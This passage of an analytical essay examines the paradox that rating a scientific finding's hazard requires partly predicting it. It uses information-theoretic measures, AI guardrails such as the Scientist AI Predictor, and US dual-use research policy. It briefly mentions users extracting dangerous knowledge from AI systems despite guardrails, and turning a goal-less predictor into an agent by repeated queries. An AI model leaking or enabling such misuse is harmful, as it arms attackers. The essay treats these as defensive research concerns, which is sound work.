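# Judging whether a finding is hazardous without partly possessing it

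## Why rating a finding's danger means predicting it

Some scientific results are true, useful and dangerous to know. Weapons research is the obvious source, but ordinary work in biology, chemistry or computer security can also produce a method that makes serious harm cheaper or easier to cause. So funders, ethics boards, journals and governments sometimes try to judge how dangerous an experiment is before anyone runs it, or how dangerous a result is before anyone publishes it. AI systems have begun to do some of this work too.

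The danger of the knowledge an experiment would produce depends on the result, so nobody can rate that danger without some expectation of what the result will be. The more accurate the expectation, the less there is left to learn from the experiment.

Suppose a laboratory wants to test eight methods, A to H, for speeding up some process. If none of them works, the result is uninteresting. If A works, little changes, because it needs equipment that only a handful of institutions own. If C works, one person with modest training could use it to hurt a great many people. A reviewer with no view on the science can say only that the experiment might be dangerous. If the reviewer works through the science and concludes, before anyone has run the experiment, that C will almost certainly succeed, they can give a much better warning, but they could also tell a malicious person which method to try.

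A *finding* is the true answer that an experiment would give, whether or not anyone has run it. The *screener* is the person, committee or AI system that decides whether an experiment may go ahead or a finding may be released. The *verdict* is the screener's decision, such as "allow" or "block", without the reasons for it. *Possession* means being able to produce a finding, or a useful part of it, with fewer resources than running the experiment would take. By that standard, the reviewer who picked out C already possesses most of what matters in the finding.

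A *harm function* H(r) gives the harm that would follow if result r became known. If p(r) is the probability that the screener gives to r before the experiment, the expected harm is the sum of p(r) × H(r) over all possible results. Suppose the harm is 1,000 units if C works and zero otherwise. A screener who gives C a 1% chance of working calculates an expected harm of 10, and one who gives it a 90% chance calculates 900. Both use the same harm function, so the whole difference comes from their predictions. If every possible result would do about equal harm, the screener can rate the experiment without predicting which one will occur.

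### Older versions of the paradox

Economists have described the same problem in judging the value of information. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. If the law let the seller keep control over the use of the information, the buyer could look first and pay later. That would help a screener little, since a law against using a dangerous finding restrains only the people who obey it. The buyer may also rely on the average value of similar information in the past. Arrow expected this to misdirect purchases wherever the same item is worth different amounts to different people, and a screener who rates whole classes of experiment takes a similar risk.

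The philosopher Karl Popper used a related idea in an argument about history. The growth of knowledge shapes history, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it, so it would no longer be future knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. People may well foresee what their successors will discover, and a successful forecast merely stops counting as "future knowledge". The objection seems right, and it damages Popper's conclusion about history. But it doesn't affect the point that matters to a screener, which is that anyone who correctly foresees a finding, with good reason, already has it.

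### A risk, judged on what the screener knows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Knowledge hazard* carries the same meaning here: a risk of harm that arises when someone knows or spreads true information. (The research organisation Convergence Analysis, in a guide to Bostrom's concept, favours keeping that phrase for information that harms the person who learns it. For screening experiments the danger to everyone else is the main concern.)

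Bostrom uses the term *data hazard* for the risk from specific information, such as the blueprint of a weapon. A general idea can also create risk without a detailed specification, because a capable developer can work out the rest, and he calls this an *idea hazard*. Sometimes just showing that something can be done makes imitators more likely to succeed.

A hazard in this sense is a risk, and a screener has to judge it before the outcome is known. Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. But there has to be a specific reason for worry, because applying the label to all of biology on the ground that any of it might one day hurt someone would make the label uninformative.

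So the size of a hazard depends partly on who is judging. Two screeners with different knowledge can read the same proposal, rate it differently and both be reasonable. The screener who said 10 in the example above made no mistake if the evidence then supported a 1% chance, even if C turns out to work. But a screener who wants a sharper rating can get one by learning more about how the experiment will come out.

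### Possibility, likelihood and details

A screener can learn three things about a dangerous result: that it is possible, how likely it is, and the details someone would need to use it.

People can foresee that something is possible without knowing how to do it. Mises Wire recalls that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. That foreknowledge was harmless, but in cases of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, knowing the general idea is dangerous even without the details. Even a harm function can then be sensitive, because an enormous number beside one result in a list of possible results shows a reader where to look.

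Rating a finding's danger requires estimating how likely the harm is. That estimate also has some value to an attacker, who would rather pay for a search that is likely to succeed. But attackers mostly lack details, which a rating does not contain. If screening can be done safely, it is because rating a finding takes less information than misusing it.

Predicting a result can give a screener most of the finding or very little of it, depending on the form of the experiment. If a laboratory plans to test whether one named method works, a screener who is justifiably 97% sure that it does already has the finding, except for confirmation. If the laboratory plans to search a million candidates for one that works, the screener may be 97% sure that the search will succeed and have no idea which candidate it will find. There are ways to measure how much of the finding the screener holds in each case.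 A harder, practical problem is that a specialist estimating how likely a method is to work will usually go through its steps, and so learn some of the details.

### Why possession matters when the screener means well

This matters largely because even a well-meaning screener who examines a finding may not be able to keep it secret forever. One reason is theft. Bostrom gives the example of a country that develops new weapons, loses the blueprints to spies and ends up fighting its own inventions. A screener's notes could be stolen too, as could the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves.

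Users can also draw the knowledge out by asking. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in which malicious users obtain dangerous knowledge from AI systems despite safety training and guardrails. The screener itself may use the knowledge later. A human reviewer goes back to a laboratory, often in the same field. An AI system may get new tools, new instructions or a new owner, and it keeps whatever knowledge it had as a screener.

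AI researchers already treat possession as something to measure in its own right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes one such test, WMDP, a set of questions that checks whether a model has knowledge that would help someone develop weapons. Its makers filtered out sensitive content before releasing it, so that the test would not itself supply that knowledge. WMDP tests only recall, not whether a model can work something out with tools over many steps, although that ability counts as possession just as much.

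Evaluators who test a model for dangerous knowledge face a problem similar to the screener's, because they often have to extract the knowledge to learn whether it is there. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists the hazardous by-products of this testing: the results, the test datasets, the techniques for eliciting capabilities, and any models that researchers train to be dangerous in order to study them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

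### Committees and machines

When a committee reviews a finished manuscript, it learns the finding from the authors, so screening adds a few people to those who already know. When it reviews a proposal, it must predict the finding itself. In both cases the committee is small and slow, its members are identifiable and have reputations to protect, and an outsider who wants their knowledge must approach them one at a time.

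An AI screener has none of these limits. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy it, and a single system can answer millions of people. Arrow's remark that a buyer can reproduce information at little or no cost now applies to the screener as well as the document it reviews.

*SciTrace* (2026) describes a simple safety module for AI research agents that reads an experiment plan and the tools the agent intends to use, then later checks the draft paper for actionable hazardous details. It returns a risk level, the categories of risk, a justification and a recommended action. The justification is riskier to pass on than the risk level and action, because a justification specific enough to persuade a colleague may repeat the details the module flagged. Even the risk level and action alone reveal something. Bostrom writes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that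 the idea is valuable. Similarly, outsiders would learn something about method C from a "block" on a proposal to test that method alone.

An AI system possesses a finding more fully if it has a *world model*, the part that represents how the world works and assigns probabilities to explanations of the data. The system can use those explanations to derive probabilities for things nobody has observed, including the results of experiments nobody has run. World models are useful to science because they make these predictions possible.

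*Scientist AI* is a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it both to design informative experiments and as a *guardrail* against dangerous ones. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action or answer will cause harm and blocks it if that probability is above a threshold. In the 2026 paper, the central component, the *Predictor*, gives the probability that a statement is true. The guardrail gets its harm estimates from the Predictor, so screening for danger relies on the same component that makes the system's predictions.

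*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, which is developing the design, gives a toy example in which a user submits the claim that certain steps would yield a dangerous product. The Predictor assigns the claim a probability of 55%. The system then estimates the harm of releasing that figure and withholds it. The user never receives the answer, but the system had it before the check began. The design keeps no memory between queries, but this helps little because the same question would produce the same answer again.

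Having no goals makes such a system less likely to misuse a finding on its own account, but does little to stop other people from misusing it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could exploit the system's theories for harm, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then carrying out the answers. The safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues does not cover deliberate misuse by humans.

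### Too ignorant, or too well informed

A screener that knows too little to see a finding's danger can fail by approving what it does not understand or by blocking whatever looks unfamiliar. Blanket blocking is not a safe default because, as Bostrom insists, ignorance has its own dangers, often greater than those of knowledge. A Scientist AI could also know too little, and the 2026 paper explicitly leaves open whether the AI's data contain enough information for it to recognise the relevant hazards.

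The opposite failure is to recognize the danger by predicting the finding itself. The screener then judges correctly but becomes another possible source of a leak, and if nobody has run the experiment, it may be the only one. Every screening procedure accepts some risk of one failure to reduce the risk of the other.

AI screeners are mostly under pressure to possess more of the findings they judge. The 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI cannot easily get around it. In research, this means a screener for a very good AI scientist must be about as good as that scientist at predicting results.

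*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports, however, that giving world-model predictions a larger role in AI agents' guardrails did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied across models and environments, and the predictions could reduce task completion and made the checks require far more resources. Those experiments concerned agents' actions, so they bear on knowledge hazards only indirectly. Still, they make it easier to imagine a screener that contains enough of a finding to be worth stealing but predicts the finding's consequences too poorly to block it.

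## Measuring how much of a finding the screener already holds

A screener may hold all of a finding, none of it, or part of it. Information theory measures partial knowledge in *bits*. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so a person facing eight equally likely answers needs three bits to identify the right one, going from eight to four, then two, then one.

*Entropy* is the average number of bits someone lacks about an answer. It is zero when the person is certain and highest when every answer seems equally likely to them. It equals the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times log2(1/probability). (Log2 is the number of halvings that bring a number down to 1, so log2(8) is 3.) *Mutual information* is the average number of bits that knowing one thing supplies about another. If a weather forecast reduces a farmer's uncertainty about rain from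 1 bit to 0.4 on average, the forecast and the rain have 0.6 bits of mutual information.

Both quantities are averages over all possible results. For a single result r, the screener assigns probability q(r) and an outsider assigns p(r). If r is true, the screener holds log2(q(r)/p(r)) bits that the outsider lacks. For example, a screener who gives the true result four times the outsider's probability is two bits ahead.

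Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, developed this measure for computer security, to count what an attacker learns by watching a program run. In their example, a password is A, B or C, and an attacker is 98% sure that it is A, but it is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now thinks B and C equally likely. His entropy has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, which would count as a loss of information if entropy were the measure. But the probability he gives to the correct password has risen from 1% to 50%, a gain of 5.64 bits. Similarly, a screener who is sure of the wrong answer has low entropy but holds none of the finding.

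Machine-learning researchers use a similar comparison. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) compares the log-probabilities that two versions of a model give to the right answer, one fine-tuned with the relevant input and one without it. An evaluator could test an AI screener in this way by asking it about completed experiments whose results it has never seen, once with the specialist literature and once without.

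### Eight additives

Suppose exactly one of eight unnamed additives produces a strong effect, and a laboratory plans to test them to find out which. An outsider with no reason to favor any of them gives each a probability of 1/8, and so has 3 bits of uncertainty about the finding.

A screener who has worked through the science gives one additive a probability of 0.65 and each of the other seven 0.05. The favourite contributes 0.65 × log2(1/0.65) = 0.404 bits to the screener's entropy and the other seven contribute 7 × 0.05 × log2(20) = 1.513 bits, for a total of 1.92 bits. If the screener is calibrated, meaning that its 65% favourites turn out right 65% of the time, it holds on average 3 − 1.92 = 1.08 of the 3 bits. The subtraction works because, as *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) explains, the known and unknown information about a variable always add up to the same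 total.

The 1.08 bits is an average over cases where the screener's favourite is right and cases where it is wrong. When the favourite is right, the screener holds log2(0.65/0.125) = 2.38 bits, which is most of the finding. When it is wrong, the figure is −1.32 bits, because the screener gave the true answer less probability than the outsider did. An overconfident screener is wrong more often, and its average would fall below zero if the favourites it gave 65% were right less than about 36% of the time. A thief who knew the screener's record could still gain from its notes by discounting its confidence, as long as its favourites were right more than one time in eight.

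How much of a finding someone possesses depends on the resources it saves them, so it helps to count trials as well as bits. The best strategy is to try the most likely answer first and work down (Massey, 1994, *Guessing and Entropy*). The outsider needs 4.5 trials on average to find the additive. Someone with the screener's probabilities needs 0.65 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 + 3 + … + 8) = 2.4, and has a 65% chance of succeeding on the first trial instead of 12.5%.

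All these figures depend on who the outsider is. A rival specialist might already give the same additive a probability of 0.40. If that additive is the right one, the screener is only 0.70 bits ahead, so stolen notes would help an amateur much more than a competing laboratory.

The share of a finding that the screener already holds also depends on how much there is to find out. Suppose the same screener is 97% sure that one named method works, and equally sure that a search through a million candidates will succeed. At most one candidate works, and the outsider gives each experiment a 50% chance. If both experiments succeed, the screener was 0.96 bits ahead of the outsider on each, but the outsider lacked 1 bit about the named method and almost 21 bits about the million candidates. The screener therefore held nearly all of the first finding and less than 5% of the second.

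### Harm that varies with the result

If every result would do equal harm, a screener can rate the experiment without knowing which result is most likely. If the harm is 40 units whichever additive works, the outsider and the screener who gives one additive a 65% chance of working both calculate an expected harm of 40, and nobody could learn from the published rating which additive to use.

*Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a study of trade-offs between useful and unwanted information, uses the term *perfect privacy* for the general case, in which an output is informative about the data someone wants to disclose but has zero mutual information with the secret. Here the secret is which additive works, and the useful information is how bad the outcome could be.

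Suppose that additive 3 carries a harm of 100 and each of the others a harm of 1, perhaps because additive 3 is the only one that an amateur could handle. A screener with uniform beliefs calculates an expected harm of (100 + 7)/8, or 13.4. A screener who assigns a probability of 0.65 to additive 3 and 0.05 to each of the others gets 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 1, or 65.4. A screener who assigns the 0.65 to a different additive gets 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1, or 6.0. Under a rule that blocks experiments with an expected harm above 20, the screener who favours additive 3 blocks the experiment and the other two allow it.

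So when harm varies with the result, a screener needs some knowledge of the result to rate the hazard. That knowledge does reduce harm. Suppose a calibrated screener reviews many such experiments and favours each additive equally often. A screener with uniform beliefs would allow them all, at an average harm of 13.4 each. The better-informed screener blocks the one in eight where it favours additive 3, which lowers the average harm per proposal to 5.2. But it still lets through 35% of the experiments in which additive 3 works, and 35% of its blocks stop experiments that would have done almost no harm.

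Even when harm varies with the result, a screener needs to predict the result only if the threshold falls between the ratings that different predictions would produce. With a threshold of 5, all three screeners would block the experiment, and with a threshold of 70, all three would allow it.

### The least a screener must know

A screener must know a minimum amount about a finding to get every such case right. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The screener's verdict depends on the finding only through the evidence the screener has about it. So the mutual information between the verdict and the finding cannot exceed the mutual information between that evidence and the finding.

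Suppose a screener always answers the question "is it additive 3?" correctly, with "block" for yes and "allow" for no. The finding then determines the verdict, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the verdict. "Block" has a probability of 1/8 and "allow" 7/8, so the entropy is 1/8 × log2(8) + 7/8 × log2(8/7) = 0.54 bits. Any screener that never errs on this question must hold at least 0.54 bits about the finding on average.

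A screener can hold the minimum number of bits and still make mistakes if they are the wrong bits. The screener with the 65% favourites holds 1.08 bits, twice the minimum, but makes many mistakes about additive 3 because its knowledge is spread over all eight additives. Under the threshold of 20, its verdicts carry only 0.18 bits about the result. A specialised screener that could tell whether additive 3 works, but could not distinguish among the others, would hold exactly 0.54 bits and make no mistakes. The general screener is less accurate but more valuable to a thief, who could copy its beliefs and get about six times as much information as its verdicts reveal.

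A screener that blocks every proposal avoids the minimum, because its verdict never varies and so carries no information. It stops additive 3, but it also stops the seven experiments in eight that would have been nearly harmless.

The same reasoning applies to a screener whose only knowledge of the finding comes from a briefing. For its verdicts always to be right, the briefing must contain at least 0.54 bits about the finding on average, however it is worded. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a chain of this kind to work out how many bits about human values a designer would have to give an AI system for it to behave safely.

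### Why the average misleads

The 0.54 bits is an average over two very different verdicts. An "allow" reveals log2(8/7) = 0.19 bits and leaves seven candidates. A "block" reveals all 3 bits, because anyone who knows the rule can infer that it was additive 3. The average is low only because the dangerous case is rare. With 1,024 additives and one dangerous one, an always-correct verdict would reveal about 0.01 bits on average, but a "block" would reveal 10.

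As more of the eight additives are dangerous, the average and the worst case move in opposite directions, until all eight are dangerous and the verdict provides no information. The table assumes that the verdict is always correct and that the outsider knows which additives are dangerous.

| Dangerous additives | Average bits the screener needs | Bits revealed by "block" | Average trials left after "block" |
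|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.54 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.81 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

A verdict carries more information on average when four additives are dangerous than when one is, but a refusal gives away much more when only one is dangerous.

Security researchers have also run into this problem. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information suits a channel that people use repeatedly, and fits poorly when an adversary sees only one output or a few. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, reproduces an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which two programs handle a secret 64-bit number. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last 9 bits. By mutual information the second leaks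 more, at 9 bits against about 8.2. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 2^55 possibilities.

Smith proposed measuring the chance that an adversary guesses the secret in one try. This works well for his two programs, but it doesn't distinguish between the additive cases because the chance is also an average over outputs. An always-correct verdict raises it from 1/8 to 1/4 whether one additive is dangerous or four are.

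*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures the leak separately for each output, as the largest factor by which that output raises the probability of any possible secret. By this measure, when one additive is dangerous, a "block" leaks 3 bits and an "allow" leaks 0.19, as above. A screening body could then set a ceiling for every verdict. A ceiling of 1 bit, for example, would permit the rule with four dangerous additives and forbid the rule with one. The paper also describes a looser guarantee that permits a small probability of exceeding the ceiling. That looks unsuitable for knowledge hazards, since a rare and very dangerous result is the sort of case it would exempt.

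A screener can go further and set different leakage limits for different cases. *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) studies releases with separate limits, some of which may be zero. A screener would want a limit of zero for additive 3. But then no verdict could change anyone's probability that additive 3 works, so the verdict could not depend on whether it works, and the screener could no longer single out the dangerous case.

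### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, give this trade-off a general form. Someone has private data S and related data X that they are willing to share. Because X would reveal something about S, they release a distorted version, Y. The *privacy funnel* is the problem of choosing the distortion so that Y reveals as little as possible about S while remaining useful enough. The leak is measured by the mutual information I(S;Y), and usefulness by I(X;Y), which must be at least a required level R.

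Their method for finding a good distortion starts by releasing X as it is. It then merges the two possible outputs whose merger reduces leakage the most, and repeats this as long as the release stays useful enough. They tried it on 1994 US census records, with age and income level as the private data and age, gender and education as the data to release. Designs that disclosed the same amount of useful information could leak different amounts of private information, so a careless design could leak more than necessary. A screening body also merges outputs when it replaces a ten-point danger scale with "allow" and "block".

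For the additives, S is which one works, X is the resulting harm and Y is the verdict. If the harm depends only on which additive works, the funnel has no slack, because every bit the verdict conveys about the harm is also a bit about which additive works. There is slack when the harm also depends on other things, such as how many people own the necessary equipment or whether a countermeasure exists. The verdict can convey information about those without indicating which additive works.

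The funnel's assumptions fit census records better than experiments that nobody has run. The designer of the release must know the probability of every combination of S and X, which for a new experiment is much of what the screener is trying to work out. The release can depend on S only through X. The funnel measures the leak as an average, so a rare "block" verdict can reveal everything even when the average is low. It also assumes that somebody already holds the data. The funnel can therefore limit what a screener reveals through its verdicts, but not what someone who stole the screener would find in it.

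Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that a small average leak limits what a broad class of adversaries can gain. If L is the largest cost or gain that an adversary's guess can bring, the leak improves the adversary's position by at most 2√2 × L × √I(S;Y) on average, where I(S;Y) is the leak in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For the always-correct verdict on additive 3, the limit is 1.74L, which offers little reassurance because no adversary could gain more than 2L anyway. Lowering the limit to a tenth of L, which may still be too much if L is a catastrophe, would require a leak below 0.002 bits.

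Mutual information is easy to calculate for the additives because there are only eight, with known probabilities. For anything more complicated, someone has to estimate it. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) notes that estimates based on neural networks need training and repeated runs for each dataset, which makes them unsuitable for deciding individual cases in real time. A screening body could use them to audit a rule across many past proposals, but probably not to judge a new one.

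### Where bits and usefulness part

A screener's 1.08 bits save an attacker 2.1 trials on average. The number of bits doesn't measure how much this helps the attacker, because that depends on what each trial requires. The saving is little help if a trial takes an afternoon, but it could determine whether the attacker starts at all if each trial takes a year and a rare machine.

Bits also don't translate reliably into numbers of trials. Massey proved that entropy sets a lower limit on the average number of guesses (once the entropy is at least 2 bits) but no useful upper limit. A screener choosing among a million candidates might be 99.8% sure of one, with the remaining 0.2% spread evenly over the others. The entropy is then only 0.06 bits, but the average number of trials is about 1,000, because the rare failures lead to very long searches. An attacker would still accept those odds, since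 the first trial nearly always works. The average number of trials is therefore misleading here, as the average number of bits was for the verdicts.

Alvim (2018) points out that some adversaries benefit from guessing only a part or a property of a secret. For example, learning that the effective additive is one of the four cheapest provides only one bit of information, but that bit could be the most useful one to an attacker with little money.

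A deeper problem is that the standard measures leave out the computation needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By the ordinary measure, these contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though real readers can't. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to the prediction methods available to a given reader. Under their definition, decryption creates information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for ordinary mutual information.

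Many scientific findings are like the coded messages. If a result follows from published theory by a very long calculation, an outsider with unlimited computing power already knows it, and a screener who has done the calculation is zero bits ahead. But actual outsiders have limited computing power, so the screener has something worth stealing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about standard information theory in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using the example of AlphaZero, an AI system that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The standard theory implies that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, since the rules and the training procedure are both short.

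So p and q in the possession formula should be the probabilities that real people and systems can reach with the time and computing power they have. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning in physics, where the accessible information depends on a system's memory, numerical precision and training time. The minimum of 0.54 bits still holds for everything the screener's knowledge implies, but a quick test may not find those bits. An AI system that gives each of the eight additives a probability of 1/8 when it answers at once might strongly favour one after an hour of computation. Evaluators who report that a system doesn't possess a finding ought to say how much computing time they allowed it.

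The measure also misses the danger in the harm function itself. A table that lists a harm of 100 for additive 3 and 1 for each of the others gives away zero bits by the formula, because a reader's probabilities stay at 1/8 each. Yet a malicious reader needs only one trial to learn whether the worst method works. The table also lets outsiders infer from a "block" that the screener has additive 3 in mind.

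This is a problem for a screening body, because applicants can't contest a rule they haven't seen. The body could publish a coarser rule that assigns one level of harm to a group of results. Such a rule reveals less, and a screener can apply it without predicting which result in the group will occur.

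## Rating the class of experiment before predicting its result

A screener can group experiments as well as results. Before working out what a proposal would find, it can look at what kind of question the experiment poses, what kinds of answer are possible and how much harm each kind could do. If that settles the matter, nobody has to predict the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the experiment at a chosen level of detail, such as "a search for a faster version of a known process", without naming the candidates.
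2. List a few broad classes of outcome that together cover everything the experiment could show.
3. Give each class a severity and a base rate, which is how often past experiments of this description ended that way. Rough ranges are enough.
4. Calculate the lowest and highest expected harm that the ranges allow.
5. Allow the experiment if even the highest figure is below the threshold, and block it if even the lowest is above. Otherwise, add a detail to the description and repeat.

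Suppose the threshold is 20 units of harm. Between 10% and 30% of past searches of this kind found an improvement that only well-equipped institutions could use, with a harm of 5 to 20. At most 1% found one that anybody could use, with a harm of 500 to 1,000. The rest found nothing. The highest expected harm is 0.30 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 16, so the screener allows the search.

With a more limited record, the screener might know only that at most 5% of searches end in the worst class. The expected harm could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 56, a range too wide to settle the decision. If the proposal shows that every candidate needs a licensed material, which limits the harm of the worst class to 250, the highest expected harm falls to 18.5. The screener can then allow the search without knowing which candidate will work.

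### Why a decision needs less than a forecast

To decide whether to block an experiment, a screener needs to know only whether its expected harm exceeds a threshold, not the probability of every possible result. If only one class of result is harmful, dividing the threshold by the harm gives the break-even probability for that class. With a threshold of 20 and a harm of 1,000, that is 2%. A screener who can only place the probability between 5% and 60% has an imprecise forecast but still has good reason to block the experiment, because the whole range is above 2%.

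Base rates also add little to what the screener possesses. Anyone with the same records would reach the same probabilities, so the screener knows no more than they do. An outsider who sees a "block" learns that the class worried the screener, but not which result in the class is true. However, a screener with no information about the particular finding can't pick out the dangerous experiments within a class, so the one search in a hundred that would end badly gets the same verdict as the other ninety-nine.

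Base rates are least useful when the possible harm is extreme. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an outcome has never occurred in n experiments, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). So it takes about 150 uneventful experiments to show that a rate is below 2%. If the harm were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be 0.002%, and the screener would need 150,000 uneventful experiments, which few fields have on record.

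### When to stop refining

Each added detail narrows the class, and enough detail would turn the rating into a prediction of the result. The screener should therefore stop adding detail once the whole range of expected harm lies on one side of the threshold, even if more would make the estimate more accurate.

The screener should also stop adding detail when the next useful detail is one that somebody would have to derive by working through the science. It is usually safe to add details that a clerk could read off the proposal or look up, such as the equipment required, the purpose of the work, who will see the data and whether a countermeasure exists. If those details don't settle the decision, the screener can hold the experiment, pass it to a more closely guarded procedure (such as estimating harm from sampled outcomes), or ask the laboratory to redesign it.

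A Scientist AI could follow this rule by querying its Predictor only for the probabilities of broad classes. The specific finding would then never appear in an answer or a log, although the system could still compute it if someone asked.

Class ratings are also quick. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect that AI scientists may send review boards many more proposals than the boards handle now. They suggest automated checks for low-risk studies that follow a template, and human committees for complex protocols in sensitive areas. Templated studies probably have the best records of past results, so their base rates should be the most reliable.

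### Severity

Researchers can sometimes decide a case on severity alone, before considering likelihood. Under a heuristic from Convergence Analysis, a researcher need not worry about information that has nothing to do with advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. For other information, the researcher judges its *potency*, which depends on how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If the potency is low, the researcher can stop there too.

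If the potency is high, the researcher considers *counterfactual rarity*, which is roughly how few other people already have the information or will soon get it. Hiding potent information that is already common achieves little, and controls on materials or equipment do more good. If the information is rare, the researcher should think harder about the hazard. Possible responses range from carrying on as normal to dropping the research and destroying the notes. Between these, the researcher can share only part of the work or show it to a few trusted people.

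A screener can judge potency from the class of outcome. Rarity is harder to judge before the experiment because it depends partly on how counterintuitive the information is, which the screener can't judge without some idea of the result. If the screener can easily predict the result from published work, other specialists probably can too, which suggests the information is less rare.

Information that specialists find obvious may still be new to the people who would misuse it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that sharing an easy discovery does little damage when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since they would find it anyway, but can be risky when they are many and unskilled. So a screener has to specify which groups are unlikely to have the information already.

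Lewis and colleagues also suggest ways to judge how much a piece of information would help an attacker. Information is more hazardous if it replaces a resource that attackers lack, or if the techniques needed to use it will soon become cheap. When an attack requires several pieces of information, the hardest to discover is the most hazardous. This last heuristic should be applied carefully, because a list of the missing pieces, ranked by difficulty, would be useful to an attacker.

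### Likelihood and the "reasonably anticipated" standard

In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) issued a policy on dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also serve harmful purposes. The policy covers outcomes that are "reasonably anticipated", meaning that people with relevant expertise would generally expect them "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". These experts don't have to be confident that an outcome will happen. The standard excludes outcomes they would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

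For one category of research, the policy combined this standard with a list of biological agents and nine broad outcomes, such as a pathogen becoming more transmissible. If a project involved a listed agent and experts would anticipate one of the outcomes, the institution or funder judged whether someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. A reviewer who knew what specialists expect from experiments of that kind could make much of this assessment without working out the specific experiment's result.

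The 2024 standard's weakness is that "non-trivial" has no number attached and does not vary with severity. An expected-harm rule requires less certainty as the harm grows. With a harm of 1,000 and a threshold of 20, a 3% chance is enough to justify a block, because the expected harm is 30. Some experts would call 3% highly unlikely, and the 2024 standard excludes unlikely outcomes however bad they are.

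That policy is no longer in force. The White House science office approved a replacement on July 20, 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. The new policy keeps the old definition almost word for word but attaches it to the phrase "has the potential".

The new United States Government (2026) policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if serious consequences for society could follow. Those consequences can include an information hazard. Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes goes to an independent body, which must make sure it falls outside the ban. The policy covers all biological agents rather than a fixed list.

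The ban depends heavily on the words "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support. Projects that officials had already flagged remain paused until the National Institutes of Health sets its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The deadline for creating the independent body was in October 2026, and the deadline for agencies' guidance was in November.

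The new policy also leaves a gap that matters for AI screeners, because it does not prohibit purely computational research unless the research involves foreign countries, institutions or people the government considers a concern. A laboratory can't use federal money to run a banned experiment, but it can use that money to have a model predict the result, and an accurate enough prediction gives the laboratory the finding anyway.

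### Combining the two

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, combine likelihood and severity in a two-part assessment that covers only information hazards. They developed it for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research organisation RAND.

Researchers complete Part I before the project is approved, usually in under 30 minutes. They first state whether the project is likely to reveal a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. If they answer "no" and their managers agree, they can skip the remaining questions about the hazard. If they answer "yes" or "maybe", they describe the information, the harm it could do, who might cause that harm and how to reduce the risk. They also list the benefits of the work.

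Part II comes within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint, because the nature of a hazard can be hard to determine until the work is under way. Researchers score several aspects of likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and average each set. A five-by-five matrix then places the project in one of four risk groups:

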